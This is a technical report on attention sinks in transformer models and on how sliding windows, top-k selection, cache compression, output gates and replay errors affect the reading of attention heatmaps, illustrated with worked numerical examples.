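Many heads perform their function only in certain rows of the attention pattern. *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (Ran-Milo, 2026) describes two cases from earlier research. A head in Google's Gemma 7B responds to apostrophes and otherwise attends to the beginning-of-sequence token. A head in Llama 2 7B has varied attention patterns on computer code but puts its attention weight on the first token in Wikipedia text.

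Such a head cannot set all its weights to zero, because the softmax makes the weights in every row add up to 1. According to the no-op ("no operation") account, the head instead learns to put nearly all its weight on a token whose value vector is close to zero. That token adds almost nothing to the head's output, and little weight is left for the other tokens.

The three-token example with "nine", "blue" and "the" shows the effect. We add a start marker before the tokens, with a score of 6 and a value vector of (0, 0), and change nothing else.

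| Token | Score | Weight without the marker | Weight with the marker |
|---|---|---|---|
| start marker | 6 | – | 0.944 |
| nine | 1 | 0.114 | 0.006 |
| blue | 3 | 0.844 | 0.047 |
| the | 0 | 0.042 | 0.002 |

The head's result shrinks from (0.156, 1.730) to (0.009, 0.096). It points in the same direction but is 18 times shorter. "Blue" still has 7.4 times the weight of "nine", so the head's preferences among the words are intact. If the value vector of the first token is zero, the result is always

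$$r_i = (1 - A_{i1}) \sum_{j > 1} \tilde{A}_{ij} v_j, \qquad \tilde{A}_{ij} = \frac{A_{ij}}{1 - A_{i1}}$$

The weights $\tilde{A}_{ij}$ are the ones the softmax would give if the first token were masked. *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (Fu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) calls the factor $1 - A_{i1}$ an implicit gate because it scales the whole head's output. In the example, this factor is 0.056.

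The first token suits this role because every later token can attend to it, while the causal mask lets it attend only to itself, so its vector can't depend on the rest of the text. In *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) placed vocabulary items at the first position in seven Llama and Qwen models. More than 98% of the items developed extreme values in a few entries of their vectors, but rarely did so at later positions. Normalisation then makes these vectors almost identical, so their keys hardly vary from text to text. If someone runs the key prompt without a start marker, a dark column under the opening "The" probably reflects its position and has nothing to do with the shop.

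Full stops and line breaks can go through a similar process. The extreme values are not essential to sinks, however. When Sun and colleagues added an extra normalisation step to a 7-billion-parameter model, the largest value fell from 3,818 to 520, but sinks remained about as common as before.

Longer contexts also dilute a sink. If its score stays 5 points above every other token's, the implicit gate rises from 0.40 at 100 tokens to 0.87 at 1,000, so the head gives more weight to the text merely because there is more of it.

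### Tests of the no-op account

The account predicts that sinks in idle heads have short value vectors. Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, prove a bound that makes the prediction precise. Suppose a head gives a sink *s* a weight of at least 1 − ε, and its result has a length of at most δ. If no value vector is longer than $V_{\max}$, the other tokens can contribute a length of at most $\varepsilon V_{\max}$, and therefore

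$$\lVert v_s \rVert \le \frac{\delta + \varepsilon V_{\max}}{1 - \varepsilon}$$

If a head gives the sink a weight of 0.95, the longest value vector has length 10, and the weighted sum of the value vectors has length at most 0.1, then the sink's value vector has length at most 0.63. A head this concentrated can't produce a near-zero output by having long value vectors cancel each other.

Fesser and colleagues then measured sinks in DINOv2-G, a large transformer that processes images. In one group, mostly in the early and middle layers, the sinks' value vectors were less than a fifth as long as ordinary ones. Setting these vectors to zero hardly changed the model's final image representations. Giving the same sinks ordinary value vectors, or removing the attention to them, disrupted the representations. The no-op account predicts this, because both changes cause a head that had been outputting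 almost nothing to produce a substantial output.

Fu and colleagues found that the first token's value vectors are close to zero in several families of language models, and tested whether those vectors matter. In Qwen3-8B, they set the first token's value to zero in every head whose average weight on it exceeded 0.75. The average score over nine benchmarks stayed at 70.4. When they zeroed it in all heads, the average fell to 64.1, and the score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 75.4 to 50.3. Qwen3-14B lost only about one point on average.

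They describe the loss from zeroing all heads as negligible, which is fair for the larger model but not for the smaller one. The first token's value evidently affects the output in heads that attend to it moderately. The experiment therefore supports the no-op account only for heads with a very strong sink, not for a head that gives the first token a weight of, say, 0.4.

Ran-Milo asks whether a softmax head could work without a sink. His artificial task contains a start token, one trigger token and other tokens with random content. At the trigger, the model must return the average of the tokens so far, excluding the start token, and at every other position it must return zero.

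Ran-Milo proves that in a one-layer model, as the error goes to zero, the weight on the start token must approach 1 at every position without a trigger. The correct output at these positions is zero, so if ordinary tokens kept substantial weight there, the value matrix would have to map them to almost nothing. But the head uses the same matrix at the trigger, where the average depends on their content. Two inputs with different content would then produce nearly the same result, although the correct answers differ. For models with several layers, he proves only that in at least one layer, the weight on the start token must approach 1 at some position.

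He also replaces the softmax with ReLU attention, which sets negative scores to zero and divides the rest by the number of tokens before the current position. The weights have no fixed sum, so a row can be all zeros. He constructs a ReLU head that solves the task exactly with no weight on the start token. Trained models behaved as the proofs suggest. Averaged over 1,000 test inputs, softmax models put nearly all their weight on the start token at positions without a trigger, while ReLU models put almost none there. The comparison isolates the sum-to-one constraint well, but the task requires a head to switch between averaging and outputting nothing, and the comparison can't show how many heads in a real model need to do that.

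Experiments on language models also support this. Su and colleagues report that in one study, adding 1 to the softmax denominator, which lets the weights add up to less than 1, reduced the first token's share of attention from 65% to 3.3%. They also note that researchers don't yet know how training shrinks the value vectors of sinks.

### Sinks that do something else

In the deeper layers of DINOv2-G, Fesser and colleagues found sinks that, unlike no-op sinks, have value vectors of ordinary length. Many tokens attend to the same sink and so receive nearly the same vector, which they call broadcasting. Removing the sink's contribution changed the model's representations. Broadcasting and no-op sinks produce similar-looking columns in a heatmap, so telling them apart requires the value vectors.

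Image transformers let every token attend in both directions, so a sink can gather information from the whole image before passing it on. Under a causal mask, the first token can attend only to itself. If it is a fixed start marker, its value vector in a given head is the same for every text, so it can add at most a constant vector scaled by its attention weight. That constant may still be useful, and Su and colleagues discuss research that treats such sinks as built-in biases. Sinks later in the text are less restricted. Fu and colleagues point out that punctuation often collects information from the preceding text, so a dark column under a full stop may well carry content.

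Sun and colleagues propose that sinks help heads concentrate on nearby text. They trained 7-billion-parameter models from scratch and tracked the sink ratio, which measures how common sinks are. The ratio was 46.0% when every position up to 4,096 counted towards the training loss. It fell to 13.0% when only positions from 1,024 onwards counted, and to 1.2% when the count started at 2,048. They infer that sinks mainly help with predictions from short contexts, by letting a head ignore distant text that isn't useful.

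These results also show that the softmax constraint isn't enough to produce sinks, because it applied equally in all these models. One possible explanation is that a head can write very little without a sink by spreading its weight evenly over a long text. The average of 2,048 unrelated vectors of equal length is about 45 times shorter than any one of them. If so, neither a dark first column nor a pale, even row shows that a head is reading anything in particular.

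### The sink logit

OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models provide a place for unused weight that isn't a token. Gollapudi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?*, mention that the gpt-oss model card describes this mechanism. Each head learns one number *b*, the sink logit, which enters the softmax denominator like an extra score but has no value vector:

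$$P_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{l \le i} e^{s_{il}} + e^{b}}$$

Fu and colleagues show that this equals an ordinary softmax followed by a gate. To see why, multiply and divide by the sum over the real tokens:

$$P_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_l e^{s_{il}}} \cdot \frac{\sum_l e^{s_{il}}}{\sum_l e^{s_{il}} + e^{b}}$$

The first fraction is the ordinary attention weight $A_{ij}$. Write lse(*s*) for the logarithm of the sum of exponentials, $\ln \sum_l e^{s_{il}}$. Dividing the top and bottom of the second fraction by that sum turns it into

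$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{\,b - \mathrm{lse}(s)}} = \sigma(\mathrm{lse}(s) - b)$$

where σ is the sigmoid, the function 1/(1 + *e*<sup>−*x*</sup>), which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The head's result is therefore the ordinary result multiplied by σ(lse(*s*) − *b*).

If two tokens have scores of 2 and 1 and the sink logit is 3, the exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 20.09, which add up to 30.19.

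| | Score | Weight in the model | Weight if the plot renormalises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token 1 | 2 | 0.24 | 0.73 |
| Token 2 | 1 | 0.09 | 0.27 |
| Sink logit | 3 | 0.67 | removed |

Here lse(*s*) is 2.31, so the gate is σ(−0.69), or 0.33. Multiplying 0.73 and 0.27 by the gate gives 0.24 and 0.09 again. Both versions correctly show that the first token has 2.7 times the weight of the second, but the renormalised one does not show that two thirds of the weight went to no token.

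Measures that assume the weights sum to 1 fail on the model's own weights. For a row of two tokens with weights 0.24 and 0.09, the effective number $E_2$ comes out as 14.7, which is impossible because the row has only two tokens. Using the renormalised weights gives 1.6. The score gap between two tokens needs no correction, because the gate cancels when one weight is divided by the other.

The gate varies from row to row even though *b* is fixed, because lse(*s*) depends on the query and the number of tokens. If all scores are 0 and *b* is 5, the gate is 0.17 at 31 tokens, 0.87 at 1,000 and 0.999 at 100,000. A sink logit that keeps a head's output small in a short prompt may therefore fail to do so in a long document. An ordinary first-token sink follows the same formula, with the first token's score in place of *b* and lse taken over the other tokens. That score depends on the query, so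 unlike *b* it can adjust from row to row. Adding 1 to the softmax denominator is the case *b* = 0.

The equivalence also shows why a sink logit can't fix dilution within a head, because it scales the attention weights of the relevant token and its competitors by the same factor. Gollapudi and colleagues tested two changes to a 0.6-billion-parameter model that searches for a document among as many as 10,000 in its context. Scaling the scores by the logarithm of the number of documents helped, but a sink term that varied with that number barely helped.

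Models with sink logits may still use the first token as a sink. Fu and colleagues saw no first-token sink in example plots from models with sink logits or output gates, but they report that the first token can receive substantial attention in DeepSeek-V4, which has sink logits. When this happens, the gate formula overstates how much the head contributes, because some of the remaining weight goes to a token that adds little to the output. Anyone plotting attention in gpt-oss should therefore check the first column as well as the sink logit's share.

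### Output gates

An output gate acts after attention has finished. The model computes the gate from the vector $x_i$ at the current position and multiplies the head's result by it:

$$r_i' = \sigma(x_i W_g) \odot r_i$$

Here $W_g$ is a learned matrix and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, compared several versions in a 15-billion-parameter model trained on 400 billion tokens. They recorded the average share of attention that went to the first token.

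| Gate | First-token share | Average gate value |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.7% | – |
| Separate for each entry of each head's result | 4.8% | 0.12 |
| One value per head | 7.3% | 0.17 |
| Shared by all heads | 30.1% | 0.27 |
| Applied to the value vectors instead | 29.7% | 0.22 |
| Learned but independent of the input | 36.4% | 0.34 |
| Confined to values between 0.5 and 1 | 45.1% | 0.65 |

The share of attention on the first token falls below 10% only when each head has its own gate, the gate depends on the current input, and it can close almost completely. Qiu and colleagues write that a gate shared across heads doesn't reduce attention to the first token, but their figures show a drop from 46.7% to 30.1%.

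Sun and colleagues obtained a similar result with their 7-billion-parameter model. The sink ratio fell from 46.0% to 6.4% with an input-dependent gate for each head, and to 4.5% with one for each entry. It stayed above 41% with gates that did not depend on the input or depended only on position. These experiments considerably strengthen the no-op account, because models that can turn off a head's output with a gate largely stop using the first token for that purpose.

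An output gate can reduce a head's output to almost nothing without changing its attention pattern, so a heatmap won't show that the head is idle. If the three-token head from the start of the report had an output gate of 0.02, its attention weights would stay the same and the cell under "blue" would be just as dark, but its output would shrink from (0.156, 1.730) to (0.003, 0.035). Without a gate, an idle head usually has a dark first column in its heatmap, or a pale row if there is a sink logit.

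The source reading may still hold for such a head, since its weights favour "blue". The head-output reading also depends on the gate value for that row. A small value isn't conclusive by itself, because the matrix after the gate may have larger entries that compensate for it. Comparing the gate with its values in other rows of the same head is more informative than comparing it with 1. If each entry has its own gate, gating can also change the direction of the result, so no single number describes its effect.

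Output gates don't remove every sink. In the image transformers that Fesser and colleagues studied, gating eliminated the detectable no-op sinks but increased the number of broadcasting sinks. A dark column that remains in a gated model's attention map is therefore a poor candidate for automatic removal.

Gated models also lost less performance when their context window was extended. Qiu and colleagues used YaRN to extend a gated and an ungated model from 32,000 to 128,000 tokens. With the extension, the ungated model's score at 32,000 tokens on RULER, a long-context benchmark, fell from 79.5 to 37.9, while the gated model's fell from 79.8 to 72.9. They suggest that ungated heads rely on attention sinks, and that the extension upsets the balance of those sinks.

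A change in β alone could have such an effect. In the example with the start marker, YaRN's β for a fourfold extension lowers the implicit gate from 0.056 to 0.022 on the same text. But the experiment doesn't separate this effect from YaRN's changes to the position encoding.

### Removing the sink from a plot

When the first token has a weight of 0.9, the rest of the row is nearly white on a heatmap, so people often drop the first column and divide the remaining weights by their sum. Suppose that in row 31 of the key prompt the first token has 0.90 of the weight, "blue" has 0.06 and the other tokens share 0.04. After renormalising, "blue" has 0.60. This is the correct share of the weight outside the first token, but "blue" still has only 0.06 of the row's total weight.

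Renormalising is legitimate if the claim concerns the relative weights of the remaining tokens and the removed token contributes almost nothing to this head's result. Comparing the length of the first token's contribution with the length of the head's whole result tests the second condition. Fu and colleagues recommend looking for a large weight together with a short value vector, which is a reasonable way to find candidates. A sink logit always meets the second condition because it has no value vector. A broadcasting sink fails it, and punctuation may too. In models with sliding windows, later rows may not include the first token, so any sink in those rows must be elsewhere.

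A renormalised plot shows the weights a head would have had with the first token hidden. It looks the same whether that token took 0.1% of the weight or 99.9%, so even a legitimate one can't support claims about how much the head wrote. In the start-marker example, the renormalised weights imply an output vector 18 times longer than the one the head produced.

If each row is renormalised without the sink before averaging, every row has equal influence, however little weight it gave the remaining tokens. For example, one row might give the sink 99% of its weight and split the rest 0.9 to 0.1 between two tokens, while another gives the sink 10% and splits the rest 0.2 to 0.8 between the same two. Averaging the renormalised rows gives 0.55 and 0.45, so the first token appears to lead. Adding up the original weights first and then renormalising gives 0.21 and 0.79.

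The top two rows can also mislead, though less seriously. Removing the first token leaves row 1 empty and row 2 with a single token, which automatically gets a weight of 1. Both rows should be blank or clearly marked.

The caption must name what the plot omits and give the share of weight it had, row by row if the share varies. It should also state that the remaining weights have been rescaled and report the check on the removed token's contribution. For a model with output gates, it needs the gate values too, because restoring the first column wouldn't reveal them. For the row above, a sufficient caption might be:

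> Row 31 is shown without its first token, which had 0.90 of the attention weight and supplied 2% of the length of the head's output vector. The other weights are divided by 0.10 so that they sum to 1. This model has no sink logit or output gate.

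## Attention windows, token selection, caches and plotting software

In many current models, a blank cell in an attention plot means that the head never computed a score for that token. People usually take it to mean that the token was of no use to the head.

### What a blank cell can mean

During generation, software stores the keys and values of earlier tokens in a key-value cache so that it doesn't have to recompute them for every new token. The cache grows with the text, and reading all of it at every step is slow, so many models limit which tokens a head can attend to. Some serving software also evicts (deletes) entries from the cache.

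| Cause of the blank cell | Attention score | Later rows of the same column |
|---|---|---|
| Query and key match poorly | Computed, and low | The token can regain weight |
| Token is outside a sliding window | Not computed | Blank from here on in this layer |
| Top-k attention didn't select the token | Not computed | The token can return |
| Software evicted the token | Key no longer available | Blank from here on in the affected heads |

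Only a low score is evidence that the token was irrelevant to the head. Plotting software often draws all four cases in white, and even the weights may not distinguish them, because very small weights can round to zero. A better plot uses the mask or the list of selected tokens to give a separate colour to cells for tokens the head could not access.

### A sliding-window layer

In a sliding-window layer, each token can attend only to itself and the *w* − 1 tokens before it. The software adds a second condition to the causal mask:

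$$s_{ij} = -\infty \quad \text{for } j > i \text{ or } j \le i - w$$

With an attention window of *w* tokens, the softmax divides the weight over at most *w* tokens. If the window is 16, row 31 of the key prompt covers tokens 16 to 31. "Blue" is token 13, so its cell in that row is blank whatever its key vector contains. In the whole heatmap, 376 cells can hold weight, compared with 496 without the window.

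Real windows are larger, from 128 tokens in *ZGCM-1* (2026) to 2,048 in *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026), so you can't detect them with a short test prompt. Most models with such windows also have global layers, which cover the whole text. The *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) lists four local layers per global layer for the smallest of these Google models and five for the rest.

According to *Storing the Gemma 4 K=V Cache Once* (2026), the 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4 has 50 layers with a 1,024-token window and 10 global layers. Each layer has 32 heads. If 2,000 tokens separated "blue" from the final "the", the cell for that pair would be blank in 1,600 of the model's 1,920 heatmaps. Even if every global head put all its weight on "blue", the average over all heads would be only 0.17. Information about "blue" could still reach the final "the" through the tokens in between.

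A window also limits dilution, because a token shares attention weight with at most *w* − 1 others, however long the text is. Plots of local and global layers therefore need different baselines.

### Image sinks with and without a window

A window can exclude the token that usually serves as the attention sink, and the effect is clearest in vision-language models, which turn an image into tokens and process them together with text. In *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen*, Zhang, Martin and colleagues (2026) studied ten such models from four families. They asked the models about small objects at known positions in images and measured how the question's tokens divided their attention over the image. They defined a visual sink as an image token outside the object that received at least 100 times an even share of attention. In seven models, these sinks received more than 15% of the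 in-image attention at the layer where they were strongest.

At that layer, they compared the attention the sinks received with the length of the vector the sinks contributed to each head's output. They also measured the cosine between the output with the sinks and the output without them, where 1 means the direction did not change.

| Model | Share of in-image attention | Contribution relative to output length | Cosine |
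|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.70 | 0.11 | 0.994 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 0.75 | 0.13 | 0.991 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 0.29 | 0.03 | 0.999 |
| Pixtral-12B | 0.77 | 0.16 | 0.983 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 0.62 | 1.20 | 0.67 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 0.65 | 1.00 | 0.41 |
| Gemma 4 E2B | 0.80 | 1.07 | 0.02 |

The first four models use full attention in every layer, and their sinks add little to the output. In Gemma 4, where most layers use a sliding window, sinks that receive a similar share of attention dominate the output. The sinks' relative contribution can exceed 1 because the other tokens' contributions partly cancel theirs.

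Because the table's first two columns have different denominators, they exaggerate the contrast within the full-attention models. In Qwen3-VL-8B, one text token takes 0.74 of the attention from the question. If it takes about as much at the layer in the table, the whole image gets at most 0.26 and the visual sinks at most 0.18, which makes a contribution of 0.11 less surprising. The value vectors' lengths are more direct evidence. In the full-attention families, the sinks' value vectors are less than a tenth as long as the median image token's, while in Gemma 4 they have ordinary lengths.

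Zhang and colleagues also changed the visual sinks directly. The keys of these sinks point in nearly the same direction as the key of the main text sink, so the researchers set that component of each visual sink's key to the image's median. In the four full-attention models with sinks, the text sink's share of attention rose by 0.10 to 0.21, and accuracy changed by at most three points. Before the edit, the most-attended image token was never on the object, so someone reading the heatmaps would have looked in the wrong place. After the edit, the most-attended token was on the object in 16 to 72% of images, although the object itself gained no attention.

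To test whether Gemma 4's attention window explained the image's large share of attention, researchers shrank the images from about 1,080 tokens to 261, so that the whole prompt fitted inside the window. In the sliding-window layers, the image's share of the question's attention fell from 0.51–0.60 to 0.14–0.19, while the text before the image, which had been outside the window, received 0.37–0.49. The smaller images were also coarser, so the test doesn't isolate the window's effect, but the result is consistent with the idea that image tokens receive attention that would otherwise go to text outside the window.

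The head-output reading is therefore well supported for Gemma 4's sinks, but the answer reading is less certain. Editing the sinks' keys changed the next-token probabilities considerably on one benchmark, with a KL divergence (a measure of the difference between two distributions) of up to 0.53, but the divergence was at most 0.002 on another. Zhang and colleagues haven't found the reason for the difference.

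Hiding every very dark image token is a poor substitute for their edit. In the Qwen3-based models with sinks, hiding these tokens recovered less than half of the improvement in locating the object. In the three models without substantial sinks, 25 to 86% of the tokens above the threshold were on the object, so hiding them removed the cells a reader was looking for.

### A layer with a separate selector

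Top-k attention chooses tokens by content instead of distance, and is unrelated to top-k sampling. DeepSeek's technical report, *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), describes how its version, DeepSeek Sparse Attention, works. GLM-5, GLM-5.1 and GLM-5.2 also use it, according to *Multi-layer Indexer* (2026).

A small component called the lightning indexer first gives each earlier token *s* a selector score for the current token *t*:

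$$I_{t,s} = \sum_j w_{t,j}\,\mathrm{ReLU}(q^I_{t,j} \cdot k^I_s)$$

The sum runs over the indexer's own heads, *w* is the weight of each head, and ReLU replaces negative products with zero. The superscripts mark the indexer's queries and keys, which differ from those of the main attention. The layer then keeps the 2,048 tokens with the highest selector scores, and its attention heads compute attention scores and a softmax over those tokens only.

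Suppose there are four earlier tokens and the layer keeps two. The indexer has two heads with weights 0.5 and 1. For token A, the products are 0.4 and −2. The negative product counts as 0, so the selector score is 0.5 × 0.4 + 1 × 0 = 0.2. The other selector scores in the table are also invented.

| Token | Selector score | Attention score if computed | Weight with selection | Weight without selection |
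|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 4 | 0 | 0.831 |
| B | 1.5 | 2 | 0.731 | 0.112 |
| C | 0.9 | 1 | 0.269 | 0.041 |
| D | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0.015 |

The heatmap shows a dark cell for B and blanks for A and D. A reader would conclude that B matched the query best, but A matched it much better and is blank because the indexer left it out. *HISA* (2026) points out that the indexer passes only the set of selected tokens to the attention. Selector scores don't scale the weights, so a reader can't work them out from the heatmap. The scores have to appear beside the heatmap, with the cutoff marked, to show whether a blank token scored just below the cutoff or far below it.

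DeepSeek trained the indexer to avoid mistakes like the one with token A. For the first 1,000 steps, it trained only the indexer, which learned to match the main attention summed over all heads. For the next 15,000 steps, selection was on and the matching covered only the selected tokens, so a token that the indexer wrongly left out didn't count in its loss. DeepSeek saw no substantial drop on benchmarks compared with the previous model, which suggests that harmful omissions are uncommon, but this does little to explain why a particular cell is blank.

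When sparse attention skips a token, a researcher can usually still compute the missing attention score. *KARA* (2026) notes that sparse attention typically doesn't reduce the cache's memory footprint, so the token's key is usually still in the cache. The score measures how well the query and key would have matched, but the model didn't use it in the original run.

In texts of up to 2,048 tokens, the selection includes every token, and the key prompt would produce an ordinary heatmap. At 100,000 tokens, about 98% of the last row is blank. The indexer makes one selection for all heads in the layer, so a cell that is blank in every head reflects that single selection.

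That decision may come from another layer. In *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), some layers reuse an earlier layer's selection. Others choose from a pool of, for example, 16,384 positions that an earlier layer assembled. Faster indexers may only approximate the selection. *AttentionIndex* (2026) measures the accuracy of this approximation with recall, the fraction of the exact top-k tokens that it recovers. At a recall of 0.95, the approximation would miss about 100 of the exact top 2,048 tokens.

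### Compressed blocks and shared keys

In some models, one column of the heatmap can represent several neighbouring tokens. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes layers that merge the keys and values of such tokens into one entry. Some layers merge a few tokens at a time and then select among the entries, while others merge many more and attend to all the entries. *Language Models Can Control Their Own Attention* (2026) reports that the smaller Flash version has 21 layers of the first kind, which select 512 entries, and 20 of the second, which read a cache compressed 128 to 1. For a text of 100,000 tokens, a heatmap from the second kind of layer would have about 780 columns for compressed blocks.

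These layers also let each query attend to a window of recent, uncompressed tokens. A recent token can therefore appear twice in one row, once on its own and once inside a block, and the two entries compete for weight in the same softmax.

Software can't divide a block's attention weight exactly among its tokens, because the compression uses separate mixing weights for each number in the vector. One token can supply most of the first number and almost none of the second. Spreading the attention weight evenly over 128 token columns would show detail the model never computed. It is better to plot the blocks and label each with the tokens it covers.

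Heads may also share keys and values. In Gemma 4 31B, the 32 query heads share 16 sets of keys and values in each local layer and 4 in each global layer. In Meta's Muse Glimmer 30B, 32 heads share only 2 sets. Heads that share keys can still have different patterns because their queries differ. But an unusual key, such as that of a sink, can produce the same dark column in all 16 Muse Glimmer heads that share it, so those 16 heatmaps aren't independent evidence.

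Layers can also share keys and values. Zhang and colleagues report that the last 20 layers of Gemma 4 E2B use those from layer 15. A tool that recomputes attention must pair each query head with the right keys, because the wrong keys can still produce a plausible heatmap.

### Layers without a softmax pattern

Hybrid models replace some attention layers with layers that have no attention pattern. For example, Kimi K3, an open model from Moonshot AI, has 69 linear-attention layers and 24 softmax layers (Rizwan, Salam and Uddin, 2026, *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?*).

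A linear-attention layer keeps a table of numbers, its state, whose size doesn't depend on the length of the text. In the simplified version that Rizwan and colleagues built for small test models, each new token updates the state *S* as follows:

$$S_t = \mathrm{Diag}(a_t)\,S_{t-1} + k_t v_t^\top$$

The factors in $a_t$ lie between 0 and 1 and make older information fade. Multiplying the state by the current query gives the layer's result, before an output gate. Expanding the recurrence shows how much of token *j*'s value vector is in that result:

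$$c_{tj} = q_t \cdot (a_t \odot a_{t-1} \odot \cdots \odot a_{j+1} \odot k_j)$$

These coefficients can be plotted, but they aren't attention weights, because they can be negative and don't add up to 1. A small coefficient may result from fading rather than a poor match. If every factor is 0.9, the key of "blue" has shrunk to 15% of its original length by the final "the", 18 tokens later. With factors of 0.99, 83% remains. Kimi K3's own layers can also overwrite parts of the state, so later tokens can change how much of an earlier one survives.

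State-space layers, another recurrent design, have no softmax pattern either, so a sink measurement in a hybrid model covers only some of its layers. Rizwan and colleagues define their sink measurement over softmax layers only, which are about a quarter of the layers in Kimi K3. Anyone who reports an average attention weight for such a model should say how many layers it was averaged over.

### When the plotted run differs from the original

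Even a correct plot may show a different run from the one that produced the text. Fast attention software works through each row in pieces and never stores the whole pattern. At 100,000 tokens and two bytes per cell, one head's full table would take 20 gigabytes. Plotting tools therefore run the saved text through the model again with slower software that keeps the attention weights. Any difference between the new pattern and the original is replay error.

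Changing only the attention software may matter little. Zhang and colleagues switched the attention software in two models and reran them on texts of up to 192 tokens. The next-token probabilities changed by about a tenth as much as under the key edit, which also had little effect. Differences in the input or the cache can matter much more.

| Source of error | Check |
|---|---|
| Retokenised text | Save the token numbers from the original run and compare them with the replay's |
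| Missing start token or chat template | Compare the prompt's token count with the server's, and print the first and last 20 tokens |
| Cache eviction | Log the evicted positions and mask them at the same steps in the replay |
| Quantisation | Use the same number format for parameters and cache, and compare the selected tokens |

Retokenisation errors occur because the same text can be split into tokens in several ways. Suppose the model generates "drawer" as two tokens, "dra" and "wer". If the tool saves only the text, the tokenizer may later encode the word as one token. The keys at that position then change, and every later row moves up by one.

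A chat template adds markers and often a system prompt around the user's message. Leaving out the template can remove the attention sink. In the vision-language models that use Qwen3 or Mistral language models, the main text sink was the first token. In those that use Qwen2.5, it was a line break in the system prompt. In Gemma 4, it was the marker that opens a turn, just after the start token. Replaying the message without the template omits that marker, so its attention weight has to go to other tokens.

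Eviction can change the output even when the deleted token carries no content. In the earlier example, deleting the start marker makes the head's result 18 times longer. Rizwan and colleagues describe an earlier finding that prediction error rises by orders of magnitude when the first few tokens are evicted from the cache, and that keeping four of them prevents this. A replay with a complete cache would show weight on tokens that the original run had already evicted. Without an eviction log, the next best check is to repeat the request with eviction turned off and see whether the next-token probabilities change.

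Quantisation stores numbers with fewer bits, which introduces rounding errors. With a softmax, an error of 0.1 in one score changes that token's weight relative to the others by about 10%. With top-k attention, a similar error in a selector score can move a token across the cutoff, changing its weight from zero to a substantial value or the reverse. DeepSeek-V4 computes selector scores in a 4-bit format, so a replay at higher precision may select different tokens near the cutoff.

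Sometimes the original run takes a shortcut that an exact replay doesn't. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash can rebuild missing sliding-window entries from only one window of recent tokens, while an exact reconstruction would need 40 times as many because the model has 40 layers. DeepSeek reports a negligible loss of performance, but a tool that replays the run still has to take the same shortcut to reproduce the computation that produced the text.

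Mixture-of-experts models add another difference, because they send each token through only a few of many subnetworks, called experts. *DeepSeek-V3.2* reports that training and inference software can choose different experts for identical input. DeepSeek therefore records the experts chosen during generation and uses the same ones in training. A replay can also reuse the original experts if the server saved the choices.

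Two further checks cover errors from any source. The first compares each generated token's probability in the original run and the replay. A large difference shows that the replay is wrong, but agreement doesn't prove that every head's pattern matches. The second saves a head's output during the original run and compares it with the replay's weights multiplied by the value vectors. In the three-token example, the saved output is (0.156, 1.730). If the tool doesn't divide by $\sqrt{d_k}$, its weights give (0.020, 1.962) instead.

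### What readers can inspect in current models

Technical reports and related papers give these designs for several open-weight models:

| Model | Attention layers | Described in |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Top-k attention with 2,048 tokens | *DeepSeek-V3.2* |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 21 layers that select compressed blocks, 20 that read all of them; recent tokens added | *DeepSeek-V4*, *Language Models Can Control Their Own Attention* |
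| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 2 sliding-window layers, 38 that combine a window with top-k attention | *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* |
| Gemma 4 31B | 50 sliding-window, 10 global | *Storing the Gemma 4 K=V Cache Once* |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 39 sliding-window, 13 global, all with output gates | *Muse Glimmer 30B* |
| Kimi K3 | 69 linear, 24 global with output gates | Rizwan and colleagues |
| ZGCM-1 | 27 sliding-window with output gates, 5 global without | *ZGCM-1* |

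None of these models uses ordinary full attention in every layer, so a plot's caption should give the layer's type as well as its number. A researcher with the parameters and inference code can recompute the masks, selector scores, attention weights and value vectors. Reproducing a particular served run also requires its token numbers and cache settings.

Users of closed models usually receive only the text, token counts and sometimes the probabilities of likely next tokens. They can't see queries, keys or attention patterns, and the developer may not disclose which types of layers the model uses. Published patterns from closed models, such as those from Claude Haiku 3.5, come from people with access to the parameters. Everyone else can only edit the prompt, as in the earlier "green drawer" test, and measure how the answer changes.

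## From attention weight to effect on the output

Even if the dark cell between the final "the" and "blue" in the key prompt correctly records the original run, we need evidence beyond the heatmap to tell whether that attention affected the head's output or the model's answer.

### Weight and contribution

The simplest evidence about the head's output is the length of each token's contribution. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, measure it after the head's output matrix, so that the result is in the same space as the vector the head writes to:

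$$\lVert A_{ij}\, f(x_j) \rVert, \qquad f(x_j) = (x_j W_V + b_V)\, W_O$$

Here $x_j$ is the vector at position *j*, $W_V$ and $b_V$ produce its value vector, and $W_O$ is the output matrix. They applied the measure to BERT, an early transformer that reads text in both directions and fills in hidden words, using 992 Wikipedia passages. The length of $f(x)$ typically varied by about 22% around a head's average.

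The variation matters more because it is related to the weights for some tokens. For the separator token that BERT's input format places after each passage, attention weight and vector length had a rank correlation of −0.69, so the heads that attended to it most tended to give it the shortest vectors. The correlation was weaker for commas and full stops (−0.25) and almost absent for other words (−0.06). As a result, separators and punctuation had large weights but generally small contributions. BERT also gave frequent words shorter vectors, although it didn't give them systematically lower weights.

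Length ignores direction, and two long contributions can cancel. Cunningham and Muça Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, therefore measure how far each contribution points along the output $o_i$:

$$c_{ij} = \frac{o_i \cdot A_{ij} f(x_j)}{\lVert o_i \rVert^2} = A_{ij} \cdot \frac{\lVert f(x_j) \rVert}{\lVert o_i \rVert} \cdot \cos(o_i, f(x_j))$$

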